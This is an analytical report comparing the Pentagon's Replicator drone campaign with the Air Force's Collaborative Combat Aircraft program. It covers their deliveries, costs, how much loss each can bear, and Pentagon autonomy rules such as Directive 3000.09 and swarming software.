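# The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft compared

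## What the two programs are and what they have delivered

The Replicator Initiative was a Pentagon campaign to field thousands of cheap drones for the air, the sea and other domains within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a US Air Force program to buy jet-powered drones that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The press often calls them "drone wingmen". Anduril, a newcomer to military aircraft, and General Atomics, the maker of the older Predator and Reaper drones, won the program's first production contracts in June 2026.

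The two efforts often come up together, but they are different kinds of thing. The CCA is a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a weapons program with its own approved requirement and its own line in the budget. It has one customer, the Air Force, which sets the requirement, runs the competition and will fly the aircraft. (According to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighter units, the Netherlands joined in April 2026 to acquire prototypes. The program is still the Air Force's.)

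Replicator had no product or office of its own. *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), a history of the campaign by Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, explains that it was neither a new organization nor a "new start" in the budget. The armed services nominated systems they had already begun to develop or buy, and they ran the purchases. Hicks chose among the nominations and used her rank to push her choices past the many offices that could each block them.

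The two programs therefore have to be judged differently. Replicator had a target number and a deadline, so anyone with the figures could tell whether it succeeded. The CCA has no comparable target, only contracts, test flights and aircraft deliveries spread over many years. A campaign like Replicator also depends heavily on its sponsor. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, described the effort in Hicks's last week in office. Hicks had attended all of its major meetings, and it was unclear whether the effort could survive without her.

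### Replicator from speech to contracts

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at an industry conference in Washington. She said the Pentagon would field attritable autonomous systems in the "multiple thousands", in multiple domains, within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders accept a higher risk of losing the system, though they may reuse it if it comes back. She also wanted the Pentagon to learn to buy faster and to repeat the process with other kinds of equipment. Sherman liked the name partly for that reason, because the replicators of *Star Trek* produce objects on demand.

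At that point nobody had yet selected any systems. Hicks had kept the plan among a small group so that no one in the Pentagon could weaken it before it became public. A steering group, which she chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met every quarter. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work between meetings.

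Replicator moved quickly mainly because offices worked simultaneously on steps they normally take in turn. Ordinarily, a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm that a system meets an approved need, passing a memo from one to the next for weeks. Under Replicator, they joined one secure call instead. Hicks and Sherman say that settling needs and choosing systems normally takes one to two years. The Replicator team had about three months, from the steering group's first meeting in late September 2023 to its December session.

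(Two dates in their account are misprints. They place that first meeting in "September 2025", but also one month to the day after the announcement, which makes it September 2023. And a speech of Hicks's that they date to August 2025 is the one she gave in August 2024; by the later date she had been out of office for seven months.)

Hicks approved a first tranche of systems shortly before Christmas 2023. The Pentagon announced part of it in May 2024 and confirmed the first deliveries a few weeks later. She approved a second tranche that summer, and it became public in November. Most of the systems in the second tranche were new to Replicator, and it emphasized software to connect different kinds of drones more than the first had. By August 2024 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts, as Albon reported in *Pentagon begins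 awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (2024).

Only a few of the systems are publicly known. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists four that officials have confirmed: AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target, then destroys itself striking it); Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X aerial drones; and Performance Drone Works' C-100 drone. Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, is reportedly a fifth. *First round of Replicator to heavily feature Army systems, Bush says* (Albon, 2024) quotes the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, describing his service as the "biggest player" in the first tranche. That fits Hicks's description of Replicator as an attempt to get many more of the systems the services already wanted, and to get them sooner.

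### How many systems arrived

Replicator's deadline was the end of August 2025. The best public evidence on whether the Pentagon met it is the recollection of a former military official at DIU, who said that month that when he left the Pentagon in June, troops had received "hundreds" of Replicator systems, with thousands more on contract and still being produced. The Congressional Research Service also reports that only hundreds had reached the field by that summer, but it too cites a single former defense official, probably the same person.

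It is still fairly strong evidence that Replicator missed its date. Deliveries began in May 2024 and took about thirteen months to reach the hundreds. To reach even two thousand by the end of August, manufacturers would have had to deliver more in the last three months than in the previous thirteen. In a September 2025 report that Hicks and Sherman cite, the *Wall Street Journal* gave delays as one reason the Pentagon moved the remaining work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

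Serving officials have sounded more positive but have not given a count. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. He did not say that thousands had been delivered, and he was defending a budget that asked for thousands more. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific and was the intended user, called the effort "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it and had made greater progress in recent months. His remarks are some evidence that the equipment is useful, since he is well placed to know, but they don't show whether thousands had arrived by August.

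The fullest account of the campaign is the insiders' history that Hicks and Sherman published in June 2026. Hicks conceived Replicator and, Robertson reported, treated its success as a referendum on her leadership. Sherman wrote the launch speech with her. They claim the effort was on track when they left in January 2025. Senior Pentagon officials whom Robertson interviewed that month gave this some support, though some of them also had a stake in the effort. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. That is plausible, because thousands of systems were already on order, but they give no figure.

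The Congressional Research Service does not give a later count either. The lack of a count is partly deliberate, since Hicks's team decided at the outset never to release some details, for fear of helping Chinese intelligence. In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review relevant to whether the chosen systems suit the Pacific's long distances and bad weather. The Congressional Research Service still described the review as ongoing in January 2026, and the inspector general appears to have published no result by December.

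### Replicator 2

The plan was always to repeat the process on another problem. In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, chose defense against small drones, to protect the most important bases and concentrations of troops. The Pentagon would request the money in its fiscal 2026 budget, as Albon reported in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (2024). Hicks took a gentler approach this time. She and Grady consulted the services and the commands before the choice, and she called each service secretary before Austin signed the order.

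In August 2025 Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead all of the Pentagon's work against small drones, and folded Replicator 2's resources into it. The task force announced its first purchase under the Replicator 2 label in January 2026. By then both halves of Hicks's original initiative had moved to other organizations, as is normal for a campaign, and their contracts and equipment continue there.

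### The CCA from five companies to two production lines

The Air Force program has moved more slowly and more publicly. It grew out of a decade of experiments by the service, its research laboratory and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, including tests of how artificial intelligence behaves in flight on three converted F-16 fighters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the Air Force gave initial design contracts in January 2024 to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. That April, it chose Anduril and General Atomics to each build test aircraft close to the production design.

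Both companies built on earlier work. General Atomics based its bid on the XQ-67A, an experimental aircraft it built for an earlier Air Force project and first flew in February 2024. Anduril acquired its design, a large uncrewed aircraft called Fury, in September 2023 when it bought Blue Force Technologies, the small North Carolina company that had been developing it.

General Atomics flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October, months late because the company wanted its semi-autonomous software ready for the first flight. In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed at General Atomics' airport in California after an autopilot program error, and testing stopped for just over a month, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

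General Atomics kept its place in the program despite the crash. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, four months ahead of schedule. Mehta and Marrow's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter programs, on how the winners were chosen. He told reporters that the Air Force had gone back to all five original companies and run a new selection, rather than just extending the prototype work. Northrop Grumman had paid for its own entry and lost. It is hard to judge from outside how open the contest was, because the two winners had received two years of government development money and the others had not.

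The contracts cover three production lots of Increment 1, the Air Force's name for the first generation of the program. Each increment has its own requirements and competition. Helfrich would not say how many aircraft each lot contains or what they cost. The stated aim in June was more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. The production aircraft are called the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, without the "Y" that marks a prototype.

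Money for the first lot was not due until fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but Anduril and General Atomics were building aircraft before then. Anduril completed its first Ohio-built Fury on 27 July, after 126 days of work, on a line designed for up to 150 aircraft a year. General Atomics said that its manufacturing was well under way. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports these figures and notes that the aircraft were still in development. Air Force units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had no operational fleet and were using test aircraft to work out how to load weapons and carry out maintenance.

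In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 and named the FQ-42A Vengeance, while the FQ-44A kept the name Fury, as Stassis reported in *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). Trevithick (2026) notes in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that this goal is higher than the service's recent plans. If the Air Force had only its 150 aircraft at the end of 2030, it would need roughly 175 more in each of the next two years, which is more than the Ohio line alone is designed to build in a year.

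In September the Air Force received a new FQ-42 at Creech, as Singsit reported in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (2026). In October General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help raise FQ-42 production, according to Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (2026).

The program has also tested weapons. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the target was digital, so the test showed that the aircraft could carry the missile and launch it on an operator's command, but not that it could shoot anything down. General Atomics' aircraft has since launched the same missile from its internal bay, Singsit reported on 2 December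 in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

Increment 2 is much less settled. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service thought it might be a more complicated aircraft with stealth technology. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) reports that by that autumn Meink was leaning toward something cheaper and less sophisticated than first planned. Nine vendors received early development contracts at the end of 2025, in a competition separate from Increment 1. In June 2026 Helfrich had no timetable to offer. *The Air Force's Next Robot Fighter Needs a New Engine* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's commercial aviation blog, reports from an industry conference in August that work on the concept will run to about mid-2027. It also reports that two new classes of engine are in development because no existing engine fits.

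### Anduril in both

Anduril makes three of the five systems named above for Replicator's first effort, counting the Dive-LD, and one of the two CCA designs in production. None of the other hardware makers on that public list builds a CCA.

Anduril was also one of Replicator's more vocal defenders. When executives complained anonymously to *Politico* in December 2023 that the effort was disorganized, Christian Brose, a senior Anduril executive, publicly told them to help or be quiet. A year later, as Hicks was about to leave office, Brose said he hoped her successors would deliver the real scale. He may well have been right both times, but he was speaking for a company that sells drones.

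Anduril supplies both programs, but the CCA is not an offshoot of Replicator. Fury was already an aircraft project when Anduril bought it, and it won its contract in the Air Force's own competition, under a requirement that Replicator played no part in setting. The Pentagon chose the Altius-600 and Ghost-X for Replicator because it wanted many more small drones within two years and needed designs that were nearly ready to build.

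## What each is for, what it costs and how much loss it can bear

Hicks built Replicator's first effort around the word "attritable", while Air Force leaders have mostly denied that it describes the CCA. The difference is partly branding, but the word also indicates how freely commanders may risk a system, which depends on the system's price and its job.

### What "attritable" means

An attritable system can be used for more than one mission, but it costs little enough that its owner can accept losing it. A one-way, or expendable, system never comes back, so every mission costs the full price of the system. A fully reusable system, such as a crewed F-35 fighter, is so valuable that commanders plan to get it back every time.

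The Air Force Research Laboratory's *XQ-58A VALKYRIE* uses the word in this sense for a jet drone the laboratory developed with Kratos. The Valkyrie can fly several missions but is cheap enough for the service to lose in combat. A project at the laboratory brought the term into wider use in the mid-2010s, according to TWZ's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative*, but the term's exact meaning has never settled.

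"Attritable" had a looser meaning under Replicator. The Congressional Research Service defines attritable systems as comparatively cheap ones that need not be reusable and for which the Pentagon tolerates a greater risk of loss. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, added a condition about secrecy in testimony to Congress in October 2023. Greenwalt (2023) argued in *DOD’s Replicator Program* that troops probably won't want to use a drone if, once it is downed, they would have to recover it from enemy territory to protect the technology inside it.

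The Switchblade 600 is not attritable by the strict definition, because it is a one-way weapon that destroys itself when it strikes. Ghost-X, a small reconnaissance drone that lands and flies again, fits the definition well. The Dive-LD is harder to classify. This undersea vehicle is reusable, but it has no public Replicator price, and the Navy would have to worry about what China could learn from a captured one. The CCA meets the requirement for reuse, since the Air Force intends to fly it again, but officials have disagreed about whether losing one is acceptable, which the definition also requires.

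In 2023 the House of Representatives proposed in its defense bill to cap the price of an expendable CCA at $3 million, an attritable one at $10 million and an "exquisite" one, whose loss would be unacceptable, at $25 million. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said he was "very opposed" to the limits and that the categories did not match what the service was doing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force ‘Very Opposed’ to Lawmakers’ Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs*. The aircraft now in production probably costs more than the highest cap.

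Kendall also called Replicator "a completely separate thing" from the CCA. Later that month, at the first meeting of Replicator's steering group, one service asked for a clear definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with some of its other modernization plans. Hicks and Sherman, who recount this, do not name the service. The Air Force is a reasonable guess, since a loose definition could have pulled the CCA into Hicks's campaign or encouraged Congress to cap the aircraft's price, but the Army and Navy also had plans to protect.

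That March, Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans at Air Combat Command, had already called it a "common misconception" that the CCA was attritable. He expected the Air Force to reuse the aircraft for perhaps 5, 10 or 15 years, although some might stay in storage until a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*, a commander could still choose to send one on a one-way mission, but the Air Force would not design the aircraft for that.

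The budgets were separate too. Kendall offered Hicks other Air Force systems for Replicator and said she liked several. But in March 2024 a spokesperson confirmed that the Air Force would spend nothing on Replicator in the coming fiscal year (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*).

Officials have since become somewhat more willing to accept losses. Air Force briefing slides from 2026 list "risk-tolerant platforms" among the CCA's attributes. The service has not decided how capable and expensive to make Increment 2. Kendall thought it should be better than Increment 1 without being exquisite, and would have accepted a price 20 to 30 percent higher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall*. General Adrian Spain, the head of Air Combat Command, has since placed it "somewhere on that spectrum from exquisite to affordable". TWZ's *USAF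 Wants Collaborative Aircraft Fleet To Stress Parts Commonality For Forward Operations* describes a proposal by Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, for more expendable CCAs, partly because they would need less maintenance.

Increment 1 seems best described as a reusable aircraft that the Air Force will risk more readily than a crewed fighter. A good part of the reason is that no pilot is aboard, rather than the aircraft's price.

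### The two jobs

Replicator was meant to spread combat power over many cheap systems, so that losing any one of them would matter little. Almost any mission could fit that aim. Hicks's examples included mobile sensors, ground robots that carry supplies or guard bases, and satellites that keep communications working. The second tranche added small drones for Army-style infantry companies, along with classified systems that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes only as low-cost long-range strike weapons and uncrewed maritime craft. Officials expected to replace the designs often and said the systems would supplement expensive ships and aircraft rather than replace them.

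The CCA has the much narrower job of helping American fighters win in the air. In 2021 General Mark Kelly, then the head of Air Combat Command, said analysis showed that the existing fighter fleet "will not succeed" in plausible scenarios for a war with China over Taiwan, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Air Force could not afford to fix the problem with crewed fighters alone, so it wanted cheaper aircraft to carry some of the missiles and sensors.

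Kendall compared the CCA to the pods that fighters now carry under their wings to find targets and jam radars. The CCA would also carry extra weapons. He wanted at least two CCAs for each crewed fighter and speculated about as many as five, if a pilot could control that many. The Congressional Research Service says CCAs could also confuse enemy aircraft and help overwhelm air defenses.

Increment 1's stated mission is air superiority, meaning enough control of the air to operate without prohibitive interference. The two missile launches in 2026 were early tests for that mission, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that another validation event was due in December.

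The aircraft has a combat radius of 700 nautical miles (about 1,300 kilometers), meaning it can fly that far, fight and return. That would be enough to cover Taiwan from Okinawa, which Chinese missiles can easily reach, but not from Guam, about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan, unless the aircraft refueled or landed somewhere else. The Air Force once considered a similar drone to escort the B-21 bomber on long missions, but Kendall said the service had analyzed the idea and found it was not cost-effective. He did not rule out having the bomber meet CCAs closer to the target.

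### The argument for cheap mass

The case for Replicator begins with China's advantage in numbers. The United States cannot quickly build enough large ships and crewed aircraft to catch up, but it could build small drones much sooner.

But a drone adds to American numbers only if it can reach the battle. The Switchblade 600 has a range of tens of kilometers, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. To hit a ship in mid-strait, American forces would have to launch it from a nearby vessel or aircraft, which the enemy could attack. Bad weather also limits small aircraft. The long-range strike weapons in the second tranche may partly solve the range problem, but they are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether they do.

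A contest of numbers could also favor China. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that a single Chinese company, DJI, had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their components. Greenwalt doubted that American industry could produce thousands of drones suited to the Pacific, and noted that many parts had no American or allied supplier. Replicator's supporters hoped that its orders would help build that industry. They can also reply that the United States needs only enough weapons to threaten the limited number of ships that could carry an invasion force, which is easier than matching China drone for drone.

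Greenwalt argued that many small systems are harder to find and stop than a few large ones. In air defense, he said, stopping dozens of incoming missiles is difficult but much easier than dealing with thousands of targets at once. Large numbers work best when each drone is dangerous enough that the defender must respond. A small drone carries a small warhead, and a captain whose ship can survive a hit may save missiles for a more serious threat.

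Large numbers of drones also need people to prepare, launch and supervise them. Mike Benitez of Shield AI, a company that makes autonomy software for the CCA, said in 2023 that most uncrewed aircraft needed four to five times as many personnel as crewed ones. He was talking about the CCA, but the Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about Replicator's thousands of drones.

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to destroy a system divided by what that system cost. If China fires a $1 million missile at a $100,000 drone, the ratio is 10, and repeating the exchange hurts China more than the United States. The ratio falls as defenses get cheaper. If a $20,000 interceptor drone can do the same job, the ratio is 0.2 and the attacker loses more money than the defender. The Pentagon chose defense against small drones as Replicator's second problem, and China has the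 same incentive to find better ways to stop cheap attackers.

Even a high ratio doesn't always deter a defender. Spending $1 million to save a billion-dollar ship is worthwhile, whatever the drone cost. The attacker's advantage matters when the defender runs short of interceptors or of money to replace them.

Jobe said the idea behind the Air Force's CCA was "affordable mass", but that means affordable relative to fighters. If a $1 million missile shoots down a $27.5 million CCA, the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.04, which is excellent for the defender. The CCA's price therefore has to be justified by what the aircraft accomplishes before it is shot down.

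Losses over Iran in 2026 have made this problem more pressing. Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026) reports that the US military had lost dozens of Reapers. DIU then asked industry for cheaper drones. Its notice called reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against increasingly cheap air defenses. A CCA costs just under that, in the high $20 millions. The comparison is imperfect, since a Reaper is a slow propeller aircraft and a CCA is a jet that will fly with fighters, but the notice weakens any claim that CCAs are cheap enough for the Air Force to stop worrying about losing them.

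### What a billion dollars buys

In March 2024 Hicks said that Replicator would cost about $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal 2024 and 2025. (That is around 0.06 percent of the defense budget in each year. Hicks and Sherman quote a figure of "about 0.5 percent", which would be more than $4 billion a year and looks like a slip.)

Because Hicks had promised to work within existing budgets, the team had to assemble the first $500 million. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to move fiscal 2023 money from other accounts, and $200 million in the fiscal 2024 appropriations. These amounts total $500 million but probably overlap. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators canceled the funding that the Pentagon had offered to move and put the money into the fiscal 2024 law. The law's published figure, "more than $200,000,000", was deliberately set below the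 real total.

The Pentagon requested the second $500 million for fiscal 2025 in classified budget lines. Congress funded the Pentagon that year through a stopgap law instead of a regular defense budget. A separate spending law in July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman believe was meant to cover Replicator's request.

Greenwalt warned that Replicator must not crowd out munitions that the Pacific already lacked, and Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the hearing, singled out long-range anti-ship missiles. Hicks assured Gallagher that she had never considered such a trade. The Pentagon says it took the money for Replicator from accounts where spending was too slow to use it.

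The Air Force has not disclosed the CCA's price, but Colonel Helfrich said in June 2026 that the program was meeting its longstanding target of roughly one-third the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow put a recent F-35A at around $82.5 million, which implies about $27.5 million for a CCA. Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* reports that Kendall earlier gave a similar figure of about $25 million. The Air Force's briefing slides include the line "Software sold separately", so the estimate may leave out the mission autonomy software, which controls how the aircraft carries out its task.

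No comparable public figures exist for what the Pentagon paid under Replicator for a Switchblade 600, a Ghost-X or a Dive-LD. The prices of two Kratos drones outside Replicator's public list give some idea of the market. The Air Wolf, a small jet based on an aerial target, cost about $450,000, according to TWZ. Trevithick (2026) reports in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* that the Valkyrie now costs $6 million to $8 million without certain mission systems. Kratos had earlier suggested that it could cost around $4 million, so prices can rise even for drones designed to be cheap.

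A billion dollars buys about 36 CCAs at $27.5 million each, or 2,000 systems at $500,000 each. About 2,000 is the smallest number that fits Hicks's promise of "multiple thousands".

The $500,000 average is very rough and could be too high or too low. Some of the $1 billion went on software to connect the drones, so counting only hardware would lower the average. However, Hicks told the services and other organizations to pay for the systems they nominated for the second tranche, apart from the connecting software, and DIU covered the early costs of many of them. If those systems count toward the total, Replicator's hardware may have cost more than the $1 billion figure suggests. The average also covers systems as different as a drone that a soldier can carry and an undersea vehicle.

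### What each sortie costs in lost aircraft

Purchase price alone is a poor guide to which system is cheaper to use, because a CCA can be reused, unlike a one-way drone. A simple way to compare them is to multiply each aircraft's price by its probability of being lost on a sortie (one flight by one aircraft). A one-way drone is always lost, so a $300,000 drone costs $300,000 per sortie. A CCA's expected loss per sortie is $27.5 million times the chance that it doesn't return.

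The two are equal when that chance is $300,000 divided by $27.5 million, or about 1.1 percent. That is one loss in 92 sorties.

| Chance of losing the CCA on one sortie | Expected loss per CCA sortie | Number of $300,000 one-way drones for the same money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $27,500 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 92 | about $300,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | $1.375 million | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10 | $2.75 million | 9.2 |

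The $300,000 price is an assumption. With the Air Wolf's $450,000 instead, the break-even point is one loss in 61 sorties. (The Air Wolf is useful here only as a price, since it need not be a one-way drone.)

This illustration leaves out a lot, such as operating costs. For the CCA, those include years of maintenance and training, though the Air Force hopes to save money by training crews in simulators. The illustration also treats all sorties as equal, but a CCA can carry air-to-air missiles hundreds of miles, while a cheap one-way drone usually carries a small warhead a much shorter distance. If one CCA sortie did the work of five drones, the Air Force could lose a CCA every 18 sorties and still break even. But an AIM-120 missile costs roughly $1 million, so firing one from a CCA costs more than three of the drones, even if the CCA lands safely.

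A loss rate near 1 percent is plausible in a serious war. Benitez, drawing on the airpower theorist John Boyd, suggested that an air force must be able to withstand losses of at least 1 percent to sustain a campaign. He pointed out that American bomber forces in the Second World War survived far heavier losses because factories were building 1,000 bombers a month.

Replacing lost aircraft could become a problem before paying for them does. If 150 CCAs each flew once a day and the Air Force lost one in every 92 sorties, about 42 would be gone after a month. Anduril's Ohio line, at its full design rate, would replace 12 or 13 of them in that time, and General Atomics would have to supply the rest. Relying on one-way drones would require far more production. Launching 150 a day would use up 4,500 in a month, while Replicator delivered only hundreds of systems of all kinds in its first thirteen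 months of deliveries.

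## What the machines decide and what people decide

Officials call the systems in both programs "autonomous", but the word covers several abilities. One is flying and navigating without a pilot at the controls, which includes following a route, avoiding obstacles and landing. Another is coordinating with other machines, for example by dividing up a search area. The most controversial is selecting and engaging targets.

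A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. An airliner's autopilot can land the plane but doesn't pick targets. A naval mine can't move itself, but it explodes without a person choosing which ship to hit.

### The Pentagon's rules

Pentagon policy mainly concerns targets. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Hicks approved it seven months before she announced Replicator.

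The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after a specific target group, such as a particular flight of four enemy fighters on a radar screen. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any fighter of a certain model that it finds over the Taiwan Strait, because a type of aircraft does not count as a specific target group.

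A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. Some homing missiles fit the definition even though they find the target with their own sensors after launch, but crews must fire them so that the selected target is probably the only one the sensors will detect.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander might meet the standard by deciding carefully when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive doesn't ban autonomous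 weapons or require a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who must approve each attack. The same was true before the 2023 revision, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out at the time.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that testing accounts for an enemy trying to defeat the weapon.

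In cases of urgent military need, any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. Hicks was the deputy secretary while she ran Replicator, and Grady, who led the steering group with her, was the vice chairman. Both were pushing the campaign to move fast, and he could have requested a waiver and she could have granted it. There is no public sign that he requested one or that she granted one.

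Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, and the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms such as reconnaissance drones. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks and target equipment, not people. Many anti-drone systems of the kind Replicator 2 was meant to supply would probably qualify. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for a crewed fighter might qualify too, but one that hunted crewed enemy fighters probably wouldn't.

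The directive's text did not change in 2025, but it may change soon. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

### Replicator's turn to software

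Replicator's first drones came from several companies and armed services and had not been chosen to work together. In February 2024, Captain Alex Campbell, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit's naval portfolio, said the second tranche would also focus on software to connect them. *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* (Albon, 2024) reports that the aims included combining several platforms to strike targets in complex threat environments.

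Software could also ease the shortage of people. A force flying 2,000 drones at once needs 2,000 operators if each drone has its own, but only 200 if one person can direct ten.

DIU announced in November 2024 that it had chosen seven software companies. Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI were to provide networking that keeps command-and-control links working when some connections fail. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were to provide software that lets large groups of different kinds of drones work as a team.

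This is the groundwork for swarming, in which uncrewed systems coordinate with one another to carry out a mission without step-by-step human direction. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service thought swarming would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence, networking or both. AI has improved quickly since then, but better AI models don't stop a network from losing its radio links.

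Drones can swarm without choosing whom to attack. An operator could select ten ships and let the drones work out which drone hits which ship. The drones would coordinate autonomously, but they would be semi-autonomous weapons because the operator chose the targets.

Officials have not publicly explained what Replicator's software may do with targets. They also would not say which weapons had gone through review under DOD Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service still lists compliance with the directive as an open question about Replicator.

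The best public evidence is about one of the drones, the Altius-600, which can use Anduril's Lattice software to recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Just Security argues that it could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack, which would make it semi-autonomous in practice. That description is three years old and comes from the manufacturer. A change of settings or orders could also move the same drone from one category to the other, and an outsider couldn't tell which applies by looking at the hardware.

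Tests of drone boats in 2025 showed that even basic coordination can fail. In August, Reuters reported that a boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. The reported causes were software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

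Neither accident involved targeting. The problems in the tests arose when one company's software controlled another company's machines, as the second tranche required.

### The CCA's software competition

The Air Force faces the same problem with the CCA and has tried to solve it with a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The government owns the standard, which specifies how mission autonomy software exchanges information with the rest of the aircraft. The aircraft's maker supplies the software that keeps it flying, and another company can supply the mission autonomy software, which determines how to carry out a task. In principle, the Air Force can replace one supplier's mission autonomy with another's without redesigning the aircraft.

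In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force (2026) announced that it had validated this approach. RTX Collins had put its software on General Atomics' aircraft, and Shield AI had put its software on Anduril's.

In June 2026, Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI won six-year agreements that make them eligible for work on the software. Only Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI also received money to develop software for Increment 1, as Defense One explains. All three had already flown their software successfully, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). Some reports of the awards count all six companies as competitors, and others count only the three that received money. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* refers to "three other firms"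 in the software contest, but one of them is Anduril, which also builds an aircraft.

The three have six months, until about mid-December 2026, to improve their software. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose one in summer 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports Helfrich's statement that the service can order software licenses from any of the six, including those it does not choose. The Air Force will also tie license payments to how suitable the software proves in operations and to feedback from its personnel, according to Airforce Technology.

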